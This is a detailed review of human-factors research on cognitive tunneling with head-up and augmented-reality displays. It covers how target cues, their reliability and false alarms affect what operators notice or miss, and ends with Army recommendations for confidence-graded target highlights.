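The comparison of positions was flawed because the distant readouts appeared against plain sky and the near one against moving ground. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, matched the brightness of sky and ground and added a distant position below the horizon. Their 32 subjects again followed the path worse with the readout over it than anywhere else. They also followed it worse than with no readout, but this difference was weaker and significant only on a one-sided test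 (two-sided p = .08). Foyle and colleagues concluded that symbols should be at least about 8 degrees from the relevant part of the scene, slightly less than the width of a fist at arm's length. However, neither study tested a position between zero and 7.7 degrees, so a much smaller separation might be enough.

In both earlier studies, each person used every position in turn. In *The Effect of Visual Location on Cognitive Tunneling with Superimposed HUD Symbology*, Dowell, Foyle and colleagues (2002) assigned 16 people to each position, so that each person could settle into a routine for scanning just one. Another 16 people saw meaningless numbers over the path. The table gives the average path error in feet.

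| Number on the display | Error without it | Error with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, over the path | 55.79 | 58.04 | +2.25 |
| Altitude, far below the path | 51.45 | 50.86 | −0.59 |
| Altitude, far above the path | 57.65 | 55.24 | −2.41 |
| Meaningless changing number, over the path | 52.29 | 54.01 | +1.72 |
| Meaningless fixed number, over the path | 52.29 | 54.31 | +2.02 |

The effect of the readout depended on its position (p = .05), but none of the three altitude differences was significant on a two-sided test. The overall effect of the meaningless numbers was not significant either (p = .10). Still, the meaningless numbers did nearly as much harm as the real readout, as the clutter explanation would predict, so the 1993 result did not rule that explanation out. Dowell and colleagues suspect that bright digits in the middle of the view are hard to ignore, whatever they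 show.

Moving information away from the scene can also slow people down if they need to combine the two. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, had 25 people wear a headset and search for one of 32 real objects around a room. Searches took 6.5 seconds on average with cues in the center of the display and 7.3 seconds with cues about 15 degrees lower. The central position saved 2.2 seconds when the cue was a picture of the target but no time when it was a map, probably because the map cluttered the view. Every target in these trials had a correct cue, so the result is not evidence about unmarked objects.

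### Whether shared motion is enough to form a group

The object-based explanation of tunneling assumes that symbols that move together, or stay still together, form a single object. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) tested this assumption and concluded that shared motion is enough to group symbols. Jarmasz's thesis describes experiments that support the same conclusion. People watched seven identical gray dots. Four stayed still, and three moved together around an ellipse, often overlapping the others. After a few seconds, two dots turned red or green, and the viewer reported whether the colors matched. Eleven people responded about 14 milliseconds faster when both dots belonged to the same group. The distance between the dots made almost no difference, which is evidence against a pure spotlight model of attention.

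The effect grew when people deliberately focused on one group. The six people tested this way responded about 80 milliseconds faster when both colored dots were in that group than when one or both were outside it. A third experiment, with five people, added trials in which they spread their attention over all the dots. Compared with those trials, focusing on one group slowed responses to the other by about 30 milliseconds and sped up responses to the chosen group by at most 9 milliseconds. If the same is true of a HUD, concentrating on the symbols slows responses to the scene more than it speeds up responses to the symbols.

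The samples were small, and the single-group advantage was not significant in the third experiment when people spread their attention. Jarmasz concluded that shared motion has only a weak effect by itself and that the person's task matters more. Jarmasz also points out that researchers had assumed, without testing, that pilots see a HUD as one object. A real HUD has many symbols, some of which move independently.

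The closest test with real symbols is in Herdman's *Assessment of Helmet-Mounted HUD Symbology Referencing Systems* (2000), in which six military helicopter pilots used a helmet display in a simulator. Herdman interpreted their responses to colored targets on the display as a sign that symbols form a separate layer when they move with the head. This evidence is indirect. Such a layer is not necessarily bad for flying, since the pilots held their heading and altitude better in a sideways maneuver with head-referenced symbols than with symbols fixed to the aircraft.

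### Drawing symbols as part of the scene

If the difference in motion causes the competition, designers can remove that difference by drawing symbols as though they were objects in the world. The Ames researchers call these "scene-linked" symbols. They are world-referenced, like the runway outline in Long's experiment, but can also depict things with no real counterpart. For example, McCann and Foyle describe a virtual billboard beside a taxiway that displays the aircraft's speed. As the aircraft moves, the billboard grows and slides past as a real one would.

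In an early test, people flew the pyramid course with virtual buildings on both sides, each 100 feet tall. The rooftops lined up with the horizon when people flew at the correct altitude. The buildings helped people hold their altitude as much as a digital readout did, without making them worse at following the path. But the buildings also showed altitude as a picture instead of a number, which might have been easier to use.

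In *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) varied the format and location of an altitude display separately. They showed 14 men the altitude as either a number or a dial, and either fixed on the screen or repeated on the ground along the path (scene-linked). All four versions improved altitude keeping equally. Path following was marginally worse with the fixed versions than with no altitude display (p = .055), and better with the scene-linked ones (p < .035), whether they were numbers or dials.

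Scene-linked symbols improved path following, which is surprising because an overlay that simply stopped competing with the scene should have had no effect on path following. The extra objects might have made the path easier to see. In a second experiment, however, dials on the path helped only when they showed altitude, not when they showed compass heading or had a pointer that never moved. Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998), in *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, then moved the altitude dials 50 to 150 feet to the side of the path, where they no longer marked it. Path following was as good as with the dials on the path, and better than with no dials.

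Levy and colleagues leave open how the benefit arises. People might attend to the dials and the path at the same time, or switch between them faster. They might also combine height and sideways position into one task and correct both with a single stick movement. Combining them would help pilots, but it would not help an operator who has to notice something unrelated to the symbol.

The other limit is that none of these studies tested whether scene-linked symbols help people notice an unexpected object. The volunteers steered through a simple simulation for dozens of trials. Long's experiment did include an unexpected object, the jet on the runway, but it did not establish that the runway outline reduced the delay.

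### What each explanation predicts for a box in a video

Unlike a HUD symbol, a bounding box on a video shares a screen with the picture and moves with the object it marks. If the eye's focus caused the competition between symbol and scene, putting both on the same screen would be enough to remove it.

If clutter causes the harm, its severity depends on how much of the picture the boxes and labels hide or crowd, and on whether the display marks targets with hard outlines or soft highlights. A thin box around one vehicle should do little harm, but twenty labeled boxes could easily hide a person on foot, even from an operator who was ignoring the boxes.

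If attention works like a spotlight, what an operator notices depends mainly on its distance from where they are attending. An operator looking at a boxed vehicle should have a good chance of noticing an unmarked person right beside it, and a worse chance if the person is at the edge of the picture.

Object-based accounts make a more mixed prediction. The box and the vehicle move together, so the operator should be able to see both without switching, much as the volunteers could use dials on the ground. If slow software makes the box trail the vehicle, some of this advantage may disappear. But an unmarked person walking past moves differently and so isn't grouped with the box or the vehicle, and the operator could miss that person even at close range. If focusing on one group mainly suppresses the others, as it did with the dots, a box that groups well with its vehicle could make the person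 harder to notice.

The two attention accounts therefore disagree most about unmarked targets close to a box. An experimenter could compare the accounts by placing unmarked targets at several distances from a boxed object and counting misses at each distance, with and without the box. The Ames experiments cannot distinguish between the accounts because their subjects had no unmarked targets to find.

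## Scouts who missed an uncued nuclear device

Unlike the NASA studies, the nuclear-device experiment gave people an unmarked target to find, and it was their top priority. Yeh and colleagues asked 16 people to act as scouts in unfamiliar country and report what was hidden there. Eight were graduate students or staff at the University of Illinois. The other eight were Army personnel. Six of them worked with the university's officer training program, and two belonged to the National Guard.

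### The search task

Each scout sat in the middle of a room about three meters square, with motionless hilly terrain displayed on three of the walls. The scene covered 270 degrees, so the scouts had to turn their heads to search it. They wore head-tracked glasses that simulated a helmet display by adding green symbols to the central 60 degrees of the view. They could still see the terrain outside that area.

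Tanks, soldiers and land mines each accounted for 30 percent of trials, and the scouts did not know which to expect. The display always cued tanks, never cued soldiers, and cued mines half the time. On the remaining 10 percent of trials, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but the experimenters made it stand out from the ground more than the other targets did. They also tried to put it where the scout's view would sweep across it. Every search began at the center wall, so if a tank was in the middle of the left wall, for example, they put the device to the tank's right, between it and the center wall.

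The cues never pointed to a wrong object, so the scouts had no reason to distrust them. An arrow meant that a tank or a mine was in that direction, but it carried no information about the device, which was present on one in ten trials with an arrow and one in ten without. Scouts therefore had as much reason to look for the device when they saw an arrow as when they didn't. "Rare" describes the device more accurately than "unexpected", the term Yeh and colleagues use. Long's pilots encountered a single jetliner, whereas each scout encountered at least 20 devices and had seen one in practice.

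A scout who found an object pressed a button on a hand-held wand, pressed another to classify the object, and then gave its compass bearing aloud. Tanks and soldiers facing left were friendly, and those facing right were hostile. After the report, the screen went dark and the next trial began, so a scout could report only one object per trial. While searching, the scouts also watched a bar on the display that represented an enemy trying to track their radio, and they had five seconds to press a button whenever the bar passed a marker.

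### What the scouts found and missed

The scouts found about 98 percent of the tanks and soldiers. The mines are the fairest test of how much the cues helped, because they appeared both with and without a cue. The scouts found nearly all of the mines either way, but they found the cued ones much faster (p = .0001). The report shows average times only in graphs, but its statistical tables imply that a cue saved about seven seconds per mine, a large saving when detection took between 5 and 15 seconds.

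The scouts found the nuclear device on 72 percent of trials when it was near an uncued soldier and on 53 percent when it was near a cued tank (p = .002). The miss rate was therefore 28 percent without a cue in the scene and 47 percent with one, a tunneling cost of 19 points. The reported test implies a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30 points. (The report also says that the scouts found 67 percent of the devices overall, which does not match the average of 72 and 53.)

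Even with no cue in the scene, the scouts failed to report more than a quarter of the objects they had been told mattered most. They watched the bar about equally well in every condition. This is some evidence that the cue did not shift their effort from the terrain to the display, although Yeh and colleagues suspect that the bar was too easy to watch for a difference to appear.

Soldiers and civilians did not differ reliably in how many targets they found or how fast they found them, and nothing in the accuracy data suggests that the cue impaired soldiers less. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Military training also had little chance to help, because the experimenters had not placed the targets as an army would. The soldiers had learned to search the ground in front of hills before the valleys, since troops avoid being caught on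 low ground. After each block of 20 trials, the scouts had to pick which of four pictures showed the targets in their true positions, and the soldiers chose correctly more often (p = .01). They tended to remember a tank as being on a certain hill, while the civilians tried to memorize its place on the wall.

### World-referenced symbols and a hand-held display

Half of the scouts had world-referenced symbols, with the reticle over the cued target and a compass scale along the real horizon. The others had screen-referenced symbols. Scouts with the world-referenced version reportedly found the device 17 percent more often, but the evidence is weak. Across all targets, the two versions did not differ significantly (p = .40), though nearly everyone found the tanks and soldiers, which left little room for a difference. The advantage in finding the device was on the edge of significance when it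 was near a soldier (p = .05), and was in the same direction but not significant when it was near a tank.

If the advantage is real, the reticle's position can't fully explain it, because the reticle never marked soldiers. On those trials, the two versions differed mainly in the compass scale. Yeh and colleagues suggest that drawing the scale on the horizon fused the display with the terrain, much as object-based accounts of attention would predict. Clutter might also explain the advantage, since the world-referenced scale disappeared whenever a scout looked down at the ground, while the screen-referenced one always stayed in view. Scouts who used world-referenced symbols were also less accurate at telling friend from foe (p = .05), for reasons that are unclear, and slower to report bearings (p = .03), probably because they sometimes had to look up to find the scale.

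*Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) reports this experiment and a second one, which compared a world-referenced helmet display with a hand-held display. In the second, cues again helped people find expected targets and made them more likely to miss unexpected ones, but the increase in misses was smaller with the hand-held display. Warden and colleagues, reviewing this and later studies by the same group, note that cues consistently worked better on a helmet display than on a head-down one, and attribute the missed targets to overlay clutter. Clutter is a less convincing explanation for the 19-point difference in the first experiment, where the scouts had the same display on both kinds of trial and the cue added only an arrow or a reticle.

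### Could the device have lost a race?

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the cue made scouts expect a target in one place, which kept them from examining the rest of the terrain carefully. But scouts could make only one report per trial, which allows another explanation. Suppose a scout looks for the device equally well on every trial and reports whichever object they find first. A cue leads the scout to the tank sooner, leaving less time to find the device. The scout would then report fewer devices near cued tanks even if the cue had not narrowed their attention.

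A simple calculation can show whether this effect would be large enough. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that search times are exponential, meaning that an object the scout has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in any given second. If the scout finds devices at a rate *d* and the tank or soldier nearby at a rate *c*, then:

chance that the scout reports the device = *d* / (*d* + *c*)

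The device comes first on 72 percent of trials if *c* is 0.39 times *d* (0.28/0.72), and on 53 percent if *c* is 0.89 times *d* (0.47/0.53). The second value is about 2.3 times the first, so both results would follow if cueing made scouts find the tank or soldier about 2.3 times faster without changing how well they looked for the device.

The measured times make a speed-up of that size plausible. If cued mines took five to eight seconds to find, the seven-second saving implies that uncued mines took 1.9 to 2.4 times as long. The report's tables imply that soldiers took, on average, roughly three to four seconds longer to find than tanks. If tanks took about five seconds, soldiers took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, which is less than the calculation requires. But these times include turning the head and pressing the button, and subtracting two seconds from both for those actions raises the ratio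 to between 2.0 and 2.3.

The race model also predicts how quickly scouts should have found the devices they did report. The table compares these predictions with the measured order, giving predicted times as multiples of the predicted time for a cued tank on its own.

| Object reported | Predicted average time | Measured order |
|---|---|---|
| Device near a cued tank | 0.47 | Fastest |
| Device near an uncued soldier | 0.64 | Third |
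| Cued tank alone | 1.00 | Second |
| Uncued soldier alone | 2.28 | Slowest |

The race model correctly predicts that scouts would find devices faster near a tank than near a soldier (p = .0001). When the competing process finishes quickly, scouts report only the devices they find early, so the reported times are short. Yeh and colleagues attribute this result to the device's placement, because an arrow toward the tank also drew the scout's view across the device. They add that the device's size and shape may have made it easy to notice once the scout was looking in the right area.

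The simple race model gets other times wrong. It predicts that scouts would find a device near a tank in less than half the time they needed to find a tank alone, but the measured difference was slight. It also predicts that they would find a device near a soldier faster than they found a tank alone, but they were slower. In a more realistic two-stage model, the scout first has to turn toward the right part of the terrain, which an arrow makes much quicker, and the two nearby objects compete only after that. This model could produce the measured order, but it has enough adjustable parts that fitting four average times would be little evidence for it.

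A race between finding the tank and noticing the device could also explain why cueing interfered less with detecting the device when scouts used the hand-held display. Someone who has to look down at a cue and then work out where it points should take longer to find the tank, which leaves more time to notice the device. The race explains the possible advantage of world-referenced symbols less well, because the two versions of the display did not differ reliably in how fast scouts found their targets.

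Missing the device in this way would still matter, because the scouts had orders to give it priority and some of them apparently reported a tank without checking for anything more important. Radiologists sometimes make a similar mistake when they stop searching an image after finding one abnormality. A rule or a reminder to keep looking might be enough to prevent operators from stopping too early, but the display itself may have to change if the cue narrows their attention while they search.

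### Tanks, soldiers and mines

The comparison has another weakness, which affects both explanations. The device appeared near either a cued tank or an uncued soldier, so the trials differed in the nearby object as well as the cue. Tanks and soldiers differ in size and shape. The experimenters gave them similar contrast with the ground but never measured how quickly people find a tank without a cue. If tanks are easier to find than soldiers, scouts would have found the tank before the device more often than they found the soldier before it, even with no arrow on the display.

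Yeh and colleagues recognized this problem and relied on the mines to measure the benefit of cueing. But they never put the device near a mine, so the mine comparison shows only how much cues help, and the 19-point drop comes from the confounded comparison.

### How to separate a lost race from narrowed attention

The most direct solution would be to let the search continue after the first report, for example by giving scouts a fixed 30 seconds to report everything they found. If they had missed the device only because the search ended when they reported another target first, they would eventually find it about as often with a cue in the scene as without one. If the cue had narrowed their attention, they would be slower to find the device while the cue was present, and might never find it. Recording the time of each report would show whether scouts recovered after reporting the cued target.

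An experimenter could also keep the rule of one report and equalize the race by using only mines and raising the contrast of the uncued ones until people found them as quickly as the cued ones. A device would appear near each kind of mine. If the race alone caused the misses, people would miss equal numbers of devices near both kinds, so any extra misses near the cued mines would have to come from the cue's effect on attention. Using only mines would also remove the difference in appearance between tanks and soldiers.

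The original data could provide part of the answer. Scouts found devices 72/53, or 1.36, times as often near soldiers as near tanks. If their searches near soldiers also lasted at least 1.36 times as long, they found at least as many devices per second of searching when a tank was cued. Yeh and colleagues also recorded how long each target was within 15 degrees of the direction the head was facing. Their analysis of how often targets came into view covered only the ordinary targets that scouts had found. The same analysis of the missed devices could show whether scouts had faced them for several seconds or had barely turned toward them.

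Warden's three experiments come closest to a search that continues after the first find, because people were told to find the routine object even when an explosive device was present. In the desktop version, people clicked on the objects they found and pressed a key when they were ready to move on, so finding the routine object did not end the trial. They missed 47.7 percent of the explosive devices when the routine object was cued and 43.5 percent when it was not, but the difference was not significant. It was also not significant across all three experiments, with 119 people (p = .14), and the confidence interval ran from about one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten more.

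That interval excludes the 19-point effect from 1998, although it slightly overlaps the range of 8 to 30 points. The effect should be smaller if the one-report rule had produced much of the original effect. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and in half of Warden's trials people used cues that they knew could be wrong, which may have encouraged them to look around more. People in the desktop version could also still stop searching early, by moving on as soon as they had found the routine object. Each of them had only two trials with an explosive device and no cue, which is very little data for the baseline.

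## What happens when target cues are sometimes wrong

In the nuclear-device experiment, every arrow led to a real target, so the scouts never had to decide whether to believe it. Real software sometimes misses targets or marks the wrong objects. These mistakes make automation bias possible, but people who know that an aid is fallible might also experience less attentional tunneling, because they have a reason to look around.

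### Doubtful cues and unexpected targets

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) tested this idea with 16 military personnel. Half of the participants flew a simulated drone over terrain and looked for camouflaged targets. The other half watched a flight someone else had steered. All of them also matched features on the ground to a map, a task called terrain association. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were right either every time or 75 percent of the time. Yeh and Wickens apparently published the full results in 2001.

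Cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, as in the nuclear-device experiment. When the cues were less reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object. But according to Warden, they also did worse on the cued targets, so both the cues' benefit and the tunneling shrank.

A simple model of visual search shows why the two might shrink together. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, assume that people inspect objects one at a time until they find the target:

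average search time without a cue = *a* + *nT*/2

average search time with a perfect cue = *a* + *T*

Here *n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time needed to inspect one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm and report the target. In the 2022 headset study, Warden and colleagues found that searching among 32 objects took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.87 seconds with an arrow that was always right. Those times imply that *T* is about 0.36 seconds and *a* is about 4.5 seconds.

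Now suppose that the arrow is right with probability *r*, and that anyone led to the wrong object notices the mistake and searches the rest of the scene as if unaided. The average time becomes:

*a* + *T* + (1 − *r*) × *nT*/2

The table applies this to the headset search. The middle row is a calculation, not a measurement.

| Cue | Average search time | Other objects inspected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 s | 16 |
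| Right 75% of the time | 6.3 s | 4 |
| Always right | 4.9 s | 0 |

A perfectly reliable cue saves time because people don't search the rest of the scene, so they also miss anything else there. When the cue is 75 percent reliable, they lose about a quarter of the time saved and look around about a quarter as much as they would without a cue.

In this calculation, though, all of the extra looking happens after a wrong cue. People would tunnel as much as before whenever the cue was right, which is most of the time. Distrust could reduce tunneling more than this, because someone who doubts every cue may look around even when the cue is right. An experimenter could find out which happened by comparing the two reliability levels using only the trials with a correct cue.

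*Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) provides some evidence that distrust carries over from one search to the next. People searched terrain with a helmet display or a hand-held one, and some cues pointed only roughly toward the target. Imprecise cues lowered people's trust, and they spread their attention more widely on trials after the automation had unexpectedly failed.

The imprecision itself did little harm, since people were slightly worse at finding cued targets when the cue was off by more than 7.5 degrees. A cue that is a few degrees off still rules out most of a wide scene, though the person then has to search a patch of ground instead of going straight to one object. Warden cites basic research by Greenwood and Parasuraman in which small, precise cues worked best when they were reliable, and cues to a larger area worked best when cues were unreliable. A display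 could apply this by outlining a whole area when the software's confidence is low and a single object when it is high.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), which seems to describe the same pair of experiments, compares the two displays in more detail. When the helmet display showed little besides the cue, people did better with it than with the hand-held display on cued targets, however imprecise the cue was, but no better on uncued targets. When the helmet display also carried information irrelevant to the task, they were worse at finding targets with it than with the hand-held display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

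*Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found that neither realistic scenery nor steering the flight oneself had a direct effect on trust in the cue. More realistic scenes made the targets harder to see, and steering took effort, which affected how people coped with unreliable cues. With only eight people steering and eight watching, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of steering on trust.

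### Unmarked tanks and marked houses

A much larger experiment seems at first to contradict the evidence for tunneling. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people (83 students and 57 online workers) to click on every tank in a series of still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. The aid marked a suspected tank with a small picture of a tank above it.

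For one group, the aid left some tanks unmarked but never marked anything else, while for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Everyone first searched nine scenes without an aid to set a baseline, then nine scenes at each of six reliability levels: 25, 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 percent. Each set of nine scenes contained 36 critical objects. At 25 percent reliability, the first group saw nine marked tanks and 27 unmarked ones, while the second saw nine marked tanks and 27 marked houses.

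The aid that left tanks unmarked never made people miss significantly more tanks than they had unaided, even when it marked only a quarter of the tanks. Monfort and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an aid that missed as many as 70 percent of the targets still improved performance. The aid that marked houses harmed performance much more. Its users were more than four times as likely as the other group to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even a fairly small share of false alarms made them miss more tanks than they had with no aid.

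The marks didn't make people overlook the unmarked tanks, probably because these tanks had little in common with the nuclear device. Unmarked tanks were common, and people expected them because they had practiced with an aid that was only 25 percent reliable. They also looked the same as the marked tanks, so anyone searching for tanks was already searching for them. People could take as long as they liked, and clicking on one tank didn't end the search the way reporting a target had for the scouts. They searched for longer when the aid left more tanks unmarked, and reported more mental fatigue afterwards, so they had evidently stopped treating the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

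The result is also less reassuring at high reliability than at low reliability, because Monfort and colleagues calculated one miss rate for marked and unmarked tanks together. Marks may have helped people find the marked tanks while making them miss more of the unmarked ones, and the two effects could have canceled out. At 25 percent reliability, three-quarters of the tanks had no mark, so people could have missed those at no more than 1.33 times the unaided rate without raising the overall miss rate. At 85 percent, only six of the 36 tanks were unmarked, so people could have missed those at up to six times the unaided rate. For example, someone who missed 5 percent of tanks unaided could have missed 30 percent of the unmarked ones and still had the same overall miss rate if they found every marked tank.

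Tunneling is most likely when the aid is usually right and unmarked targets are rare. As the software improves, the targets it still misses become more like the nuclear device and less like the tanks in most of these scenes. This experiment's best test of tunneling would be a separate miss rate for the unmarked tanks at 85 percent.

### Why marked houses made people miss marked tanks

Monfort and colleagues think that people missed tanks because the false alarms made them give up. As the number of marked houses rose, people spent less time on each scene, and they reported less mental fatigue than the other group. They also became more likely to click on a marked house, whereas the usual "cry wolf" effect would have made them ignore more marks. The tanks they missed because of false alarms all had marks above them, so the misses came from neither tunneling on a cued place nor trusting the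 aid when it marked nothing.

The experiment's design could explain at least part of this. Marked houses replaced tanks, so there were fewer tanks when there were more false alarms. At 25 percent reliability, people with the false-alarm aid had nine tanks to find in nine scenes, while the other group had 36. Having fewer tanks to click on would shorten the search even for someone trying just as hard. People also tend to miss targets they rarely encounter. Keeping all 36 tanks and adding the marked houses would have separated the effect of false alarms from the effect of having few tanks.

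With the false-alarm aid, people were much more likely to miss distant tanks than close ones. They were also more likely to click on a house the aid had marked if it was far away. A mark is hard to check when the object is only a few pixels wide. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if software isn't reliable enough at long range, it could mark only the closer targets while operators concentrate on the distant ones. The nuclear-device experiment is a reason for caution, since marks on nearby vehicles might draw attention away from the part of the scene the operator is supposed to be searching.

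False alarms can be more harmful than misses even when the cues add no visual clutter. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that gave an alert in a synthesized voice when it classified the gauge as outside its safe range. The gauge actually left that range on 40 of the 80 trials. The table shows how often each aid was right and how well people could tell failures from normal readings, measured by d′ (a score that is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy).

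| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed failures | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

Both imperfect aids were right on 60 percent of trials, but students did worse with the aid that gave false alarms than with the one that missed failures (p < .01). They also did worse with the false-alarm aid than with no aid, while students whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group. As with the unmarked tanks, people coped well with the misses and caught about 95 percent of the failures that the aid had missed.

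Dixon and colleagues examined the difference between compliance, which is how far people act on an alert, and reliance, which is how far they depend on the aid when it is silent. Their results suggest that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Yet they steered less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, even on trials when nothing was wrong and the aid stayed silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge anyway.

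That kind of distrust could help an operator watching a video by giving them a reason to look at the unmarked parts of the picture, but it also made the students steer worse. And if Monfort and colleagues are right that people who saw many false alarms gave up, distrust doesn't always lead to more checking. Incentives may explain the difference, since Dixon and colleagues paid bonuses for good performance, while the people searching for tanks received course credit or a flat three dollars.

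### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Warden cites a 2007 estimate by Wickens and Dixon that people do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability falls below about 70 percent. The tank experiment shows that a single threshold is not enough, because missed targets and false alarms affect performance differently. "Reliability" meant recall (the share of real targets that the software marks) for one group and precision (the share of its marks that are on real targets) for the other. People did no worse than unaided when the aid marked only a quarter of the tanks and nothing else. When it marked every tank, a modest share of false alarms was enough to make them do worse than unaided.

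Designers usually change the rates of misses and false alarms together, by moving the threshold at which the software reports a target. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (*Human Factors*, 2007) says that they often set it low because they assume a missed target is worse than a false alarm, and warns that a flood of false alarms can lead people to ignore the aid. Designers can't use the tank or gauge experiments to decide where to set the threshold, because both compared equal numbers of misses and false alarms, whereas lowering a real threshold might add ten false alarms for each additional target found.

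Letting operators choose the threshold may not solve the problem. People in the tank experiment reported trusting the two kinds of aid about equally at each level of reliability, even though one kind made them miss far more tanks. They seem to have judged the aid by how often it was wrong, without noticing how its errors affected their performance. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far soldiers can raise a sensor's sensitivity, or training them on the consequences. A soldier worried about missing an enemy vehicle has a reason to raise it too far.

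### Following a cue to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues (2023) tested whether the most helpful cue does the most harm when it is wrong. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, they studied a picture of the object for up to five seconds. They then searched with no cue, an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its location, or an icon that kept the picture in view.

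The cues were always right for half of the students. The other half knew that the cues might be wrong, which happened on one cued trial in six. On those trials, a similar object replaced the target, and the arrow or map pointed to it. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". Students received no feedback, so anyone who accepted a look-alike would not have learned of the mistake.

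When the cue was right, students were correct on 89 percent of trials with the arrow and 80 percent with the icon, compared with 65 percent overall without a cue. When it was wrong, they were correct on only 13 percent of trials with the arrow and 43 percent with the icon. (The article also gives 57 percent for the icon, but 43 percent fits its other figures better.) Results with the map were almost the same as with the arrow. Students who accepted the arrow's wrong suggestion took 11 seconds on average, about as long as with a correct arrow, while those who overruled it took 41 seconds.

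Warden and colleagues conclude that the more effective a cue is, the more blindly people follow it. They attribute this partly to the arrow's realism, since it was the only world-referenced cue and pointed at the object itself. But the map was screen-referenced and produced almost the same errors, so realism can't be the main reason. The arrow and the map both gave a location without showing what the target looked like. Students who used them had to compare the look-alike with a memory of the target, because only the icon gave them a picture to check against.

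The icon also showed the true target, even when that target was missing, and never pointed to the look-alike as the arrow did. On 57 percent of the trials with a missing target, students with the icon still failed to report that it was missing. Many of the 87 percent who went wrong with the arrow might therefore have gone wrong without it, because the look-alike was convincing and confirming that something is absent means checking the whole room. Warden and colleagues allow for ordinary mistakes by using the unaided error rate, which they put at about 30 percent. That rate is probably too low for this purpose, because it includes trials in which the target was present.

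The times for overruling the arrow come from only about seven trials, out of 56 in which the arrow was wrong (two for each of the 28 students in the unreliable group). The difference in accuracy between the arrow and the icon is better supported, since it was very large compared with the variation between students.

Even so, the arrow was the better cue overall if every error counts equally. Over six trials, five with a correct cue and one with a wrong cue, people using the arrow would make an average of 0.45 fewer errors on the correct-cue trials and 0.30 more on the wrong-cue trial than people using the icon. The icon is better only if an error on a wrong-cue trial is more than 1.5 times as bad as an error on a correct-cue trial. That is probably true for someone choosing what to fire at, when the look-alike could be a civilian vehicle, but it might not be in a warehouse.

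Military personnel also follow wrong cues, though perhaps less often. Warden reports that people in the simulated drone flights accepted a wrongly cued object as a target 40 percent of the time. If one cue in four was wrong, people would have reported the wrong object in about one cued trial in ten. The rate might be lower because of military experience, or equally because the wrong objects looked less like the target than the toy-block look-alikes did.

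The toy-block search had no second, more important object to find, so its results are about following a wrong cue, not about tunneling. The remedies for the two problems may conflict. An operator told to examine every marked object carefully should accept fewer wrong marks but will have less time to look at everything else. The students who overruled the arrow took an extra 30 seconds on average. They would have had a good chance of noticing something unmarked if they spent that time searching the room for the real target, but not if they spent it studying the look-alike. The headset already tracked where they were looking in order to record their choices, so a similar experiment with an unmarked, high-priority object could measure both tunneling and the following of wrong cues.

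## Soldiers judging friend or foe with bounding boxes

The cues in those experiments looked the same whether they were right or wrong, so people had to work out which ones to believe. US Army researchers have proposed displays that would show how sure the software is. In *Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations*, published in the US defense periodical *DSIAC Journal*, Larkin, Geuss and colleagues (2020) made seven recommendations for aided target recognition, software that detects, labels and highlights possible targets for a human operator. The recommendations were meant for rifle scopes and head-up displays used by soldiers on foot. The two main ones were that a highlight should show degrees of threat and certainty, and that it should be part of the target's appearance instead of a separate shape around it.

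### The case against plain boxes

The first recommendation is based on how often the software is likely to change its classification of a person. Targets may be partly hidden, the training data is imperfect, and people on a battlefield draw weapons and put them away. A display with only two categories might therefore keep switching the same person between "threat" and "not a threat". Larkin and colleagues expect these changes to pull attention to one spot and away from other targets. They also worry that a soldier may learn to ignore someone the display first marked as harmless, and then miss a threat from that person or someone nearby. If a doubtful threat looks the same as a near-certain one, soldiers may give both equal attention.

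The argument against a separate shape is that people can keep only a small amount of visual information in mind at once (their visual working memory), and a box may make the viewer attend to both the box and its contents. Larkin and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologist Anne Treisman that implies people can process several levels of one feature together more easily than several different features. Three shades of yellow should therefore be easier to take in than three colors. By the same reasoning, a percentage printed next to a box is one more thing to read.

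Larkin and colleagues suggest giving every person the software detects a soft glow of the same color, which would gradually brighten as the estimated threat rose. They recommend yellow as a starting point, because soldiers could confuse red with an aiming mark and green with foliage, and color-blind soldiers may have trouble with both.

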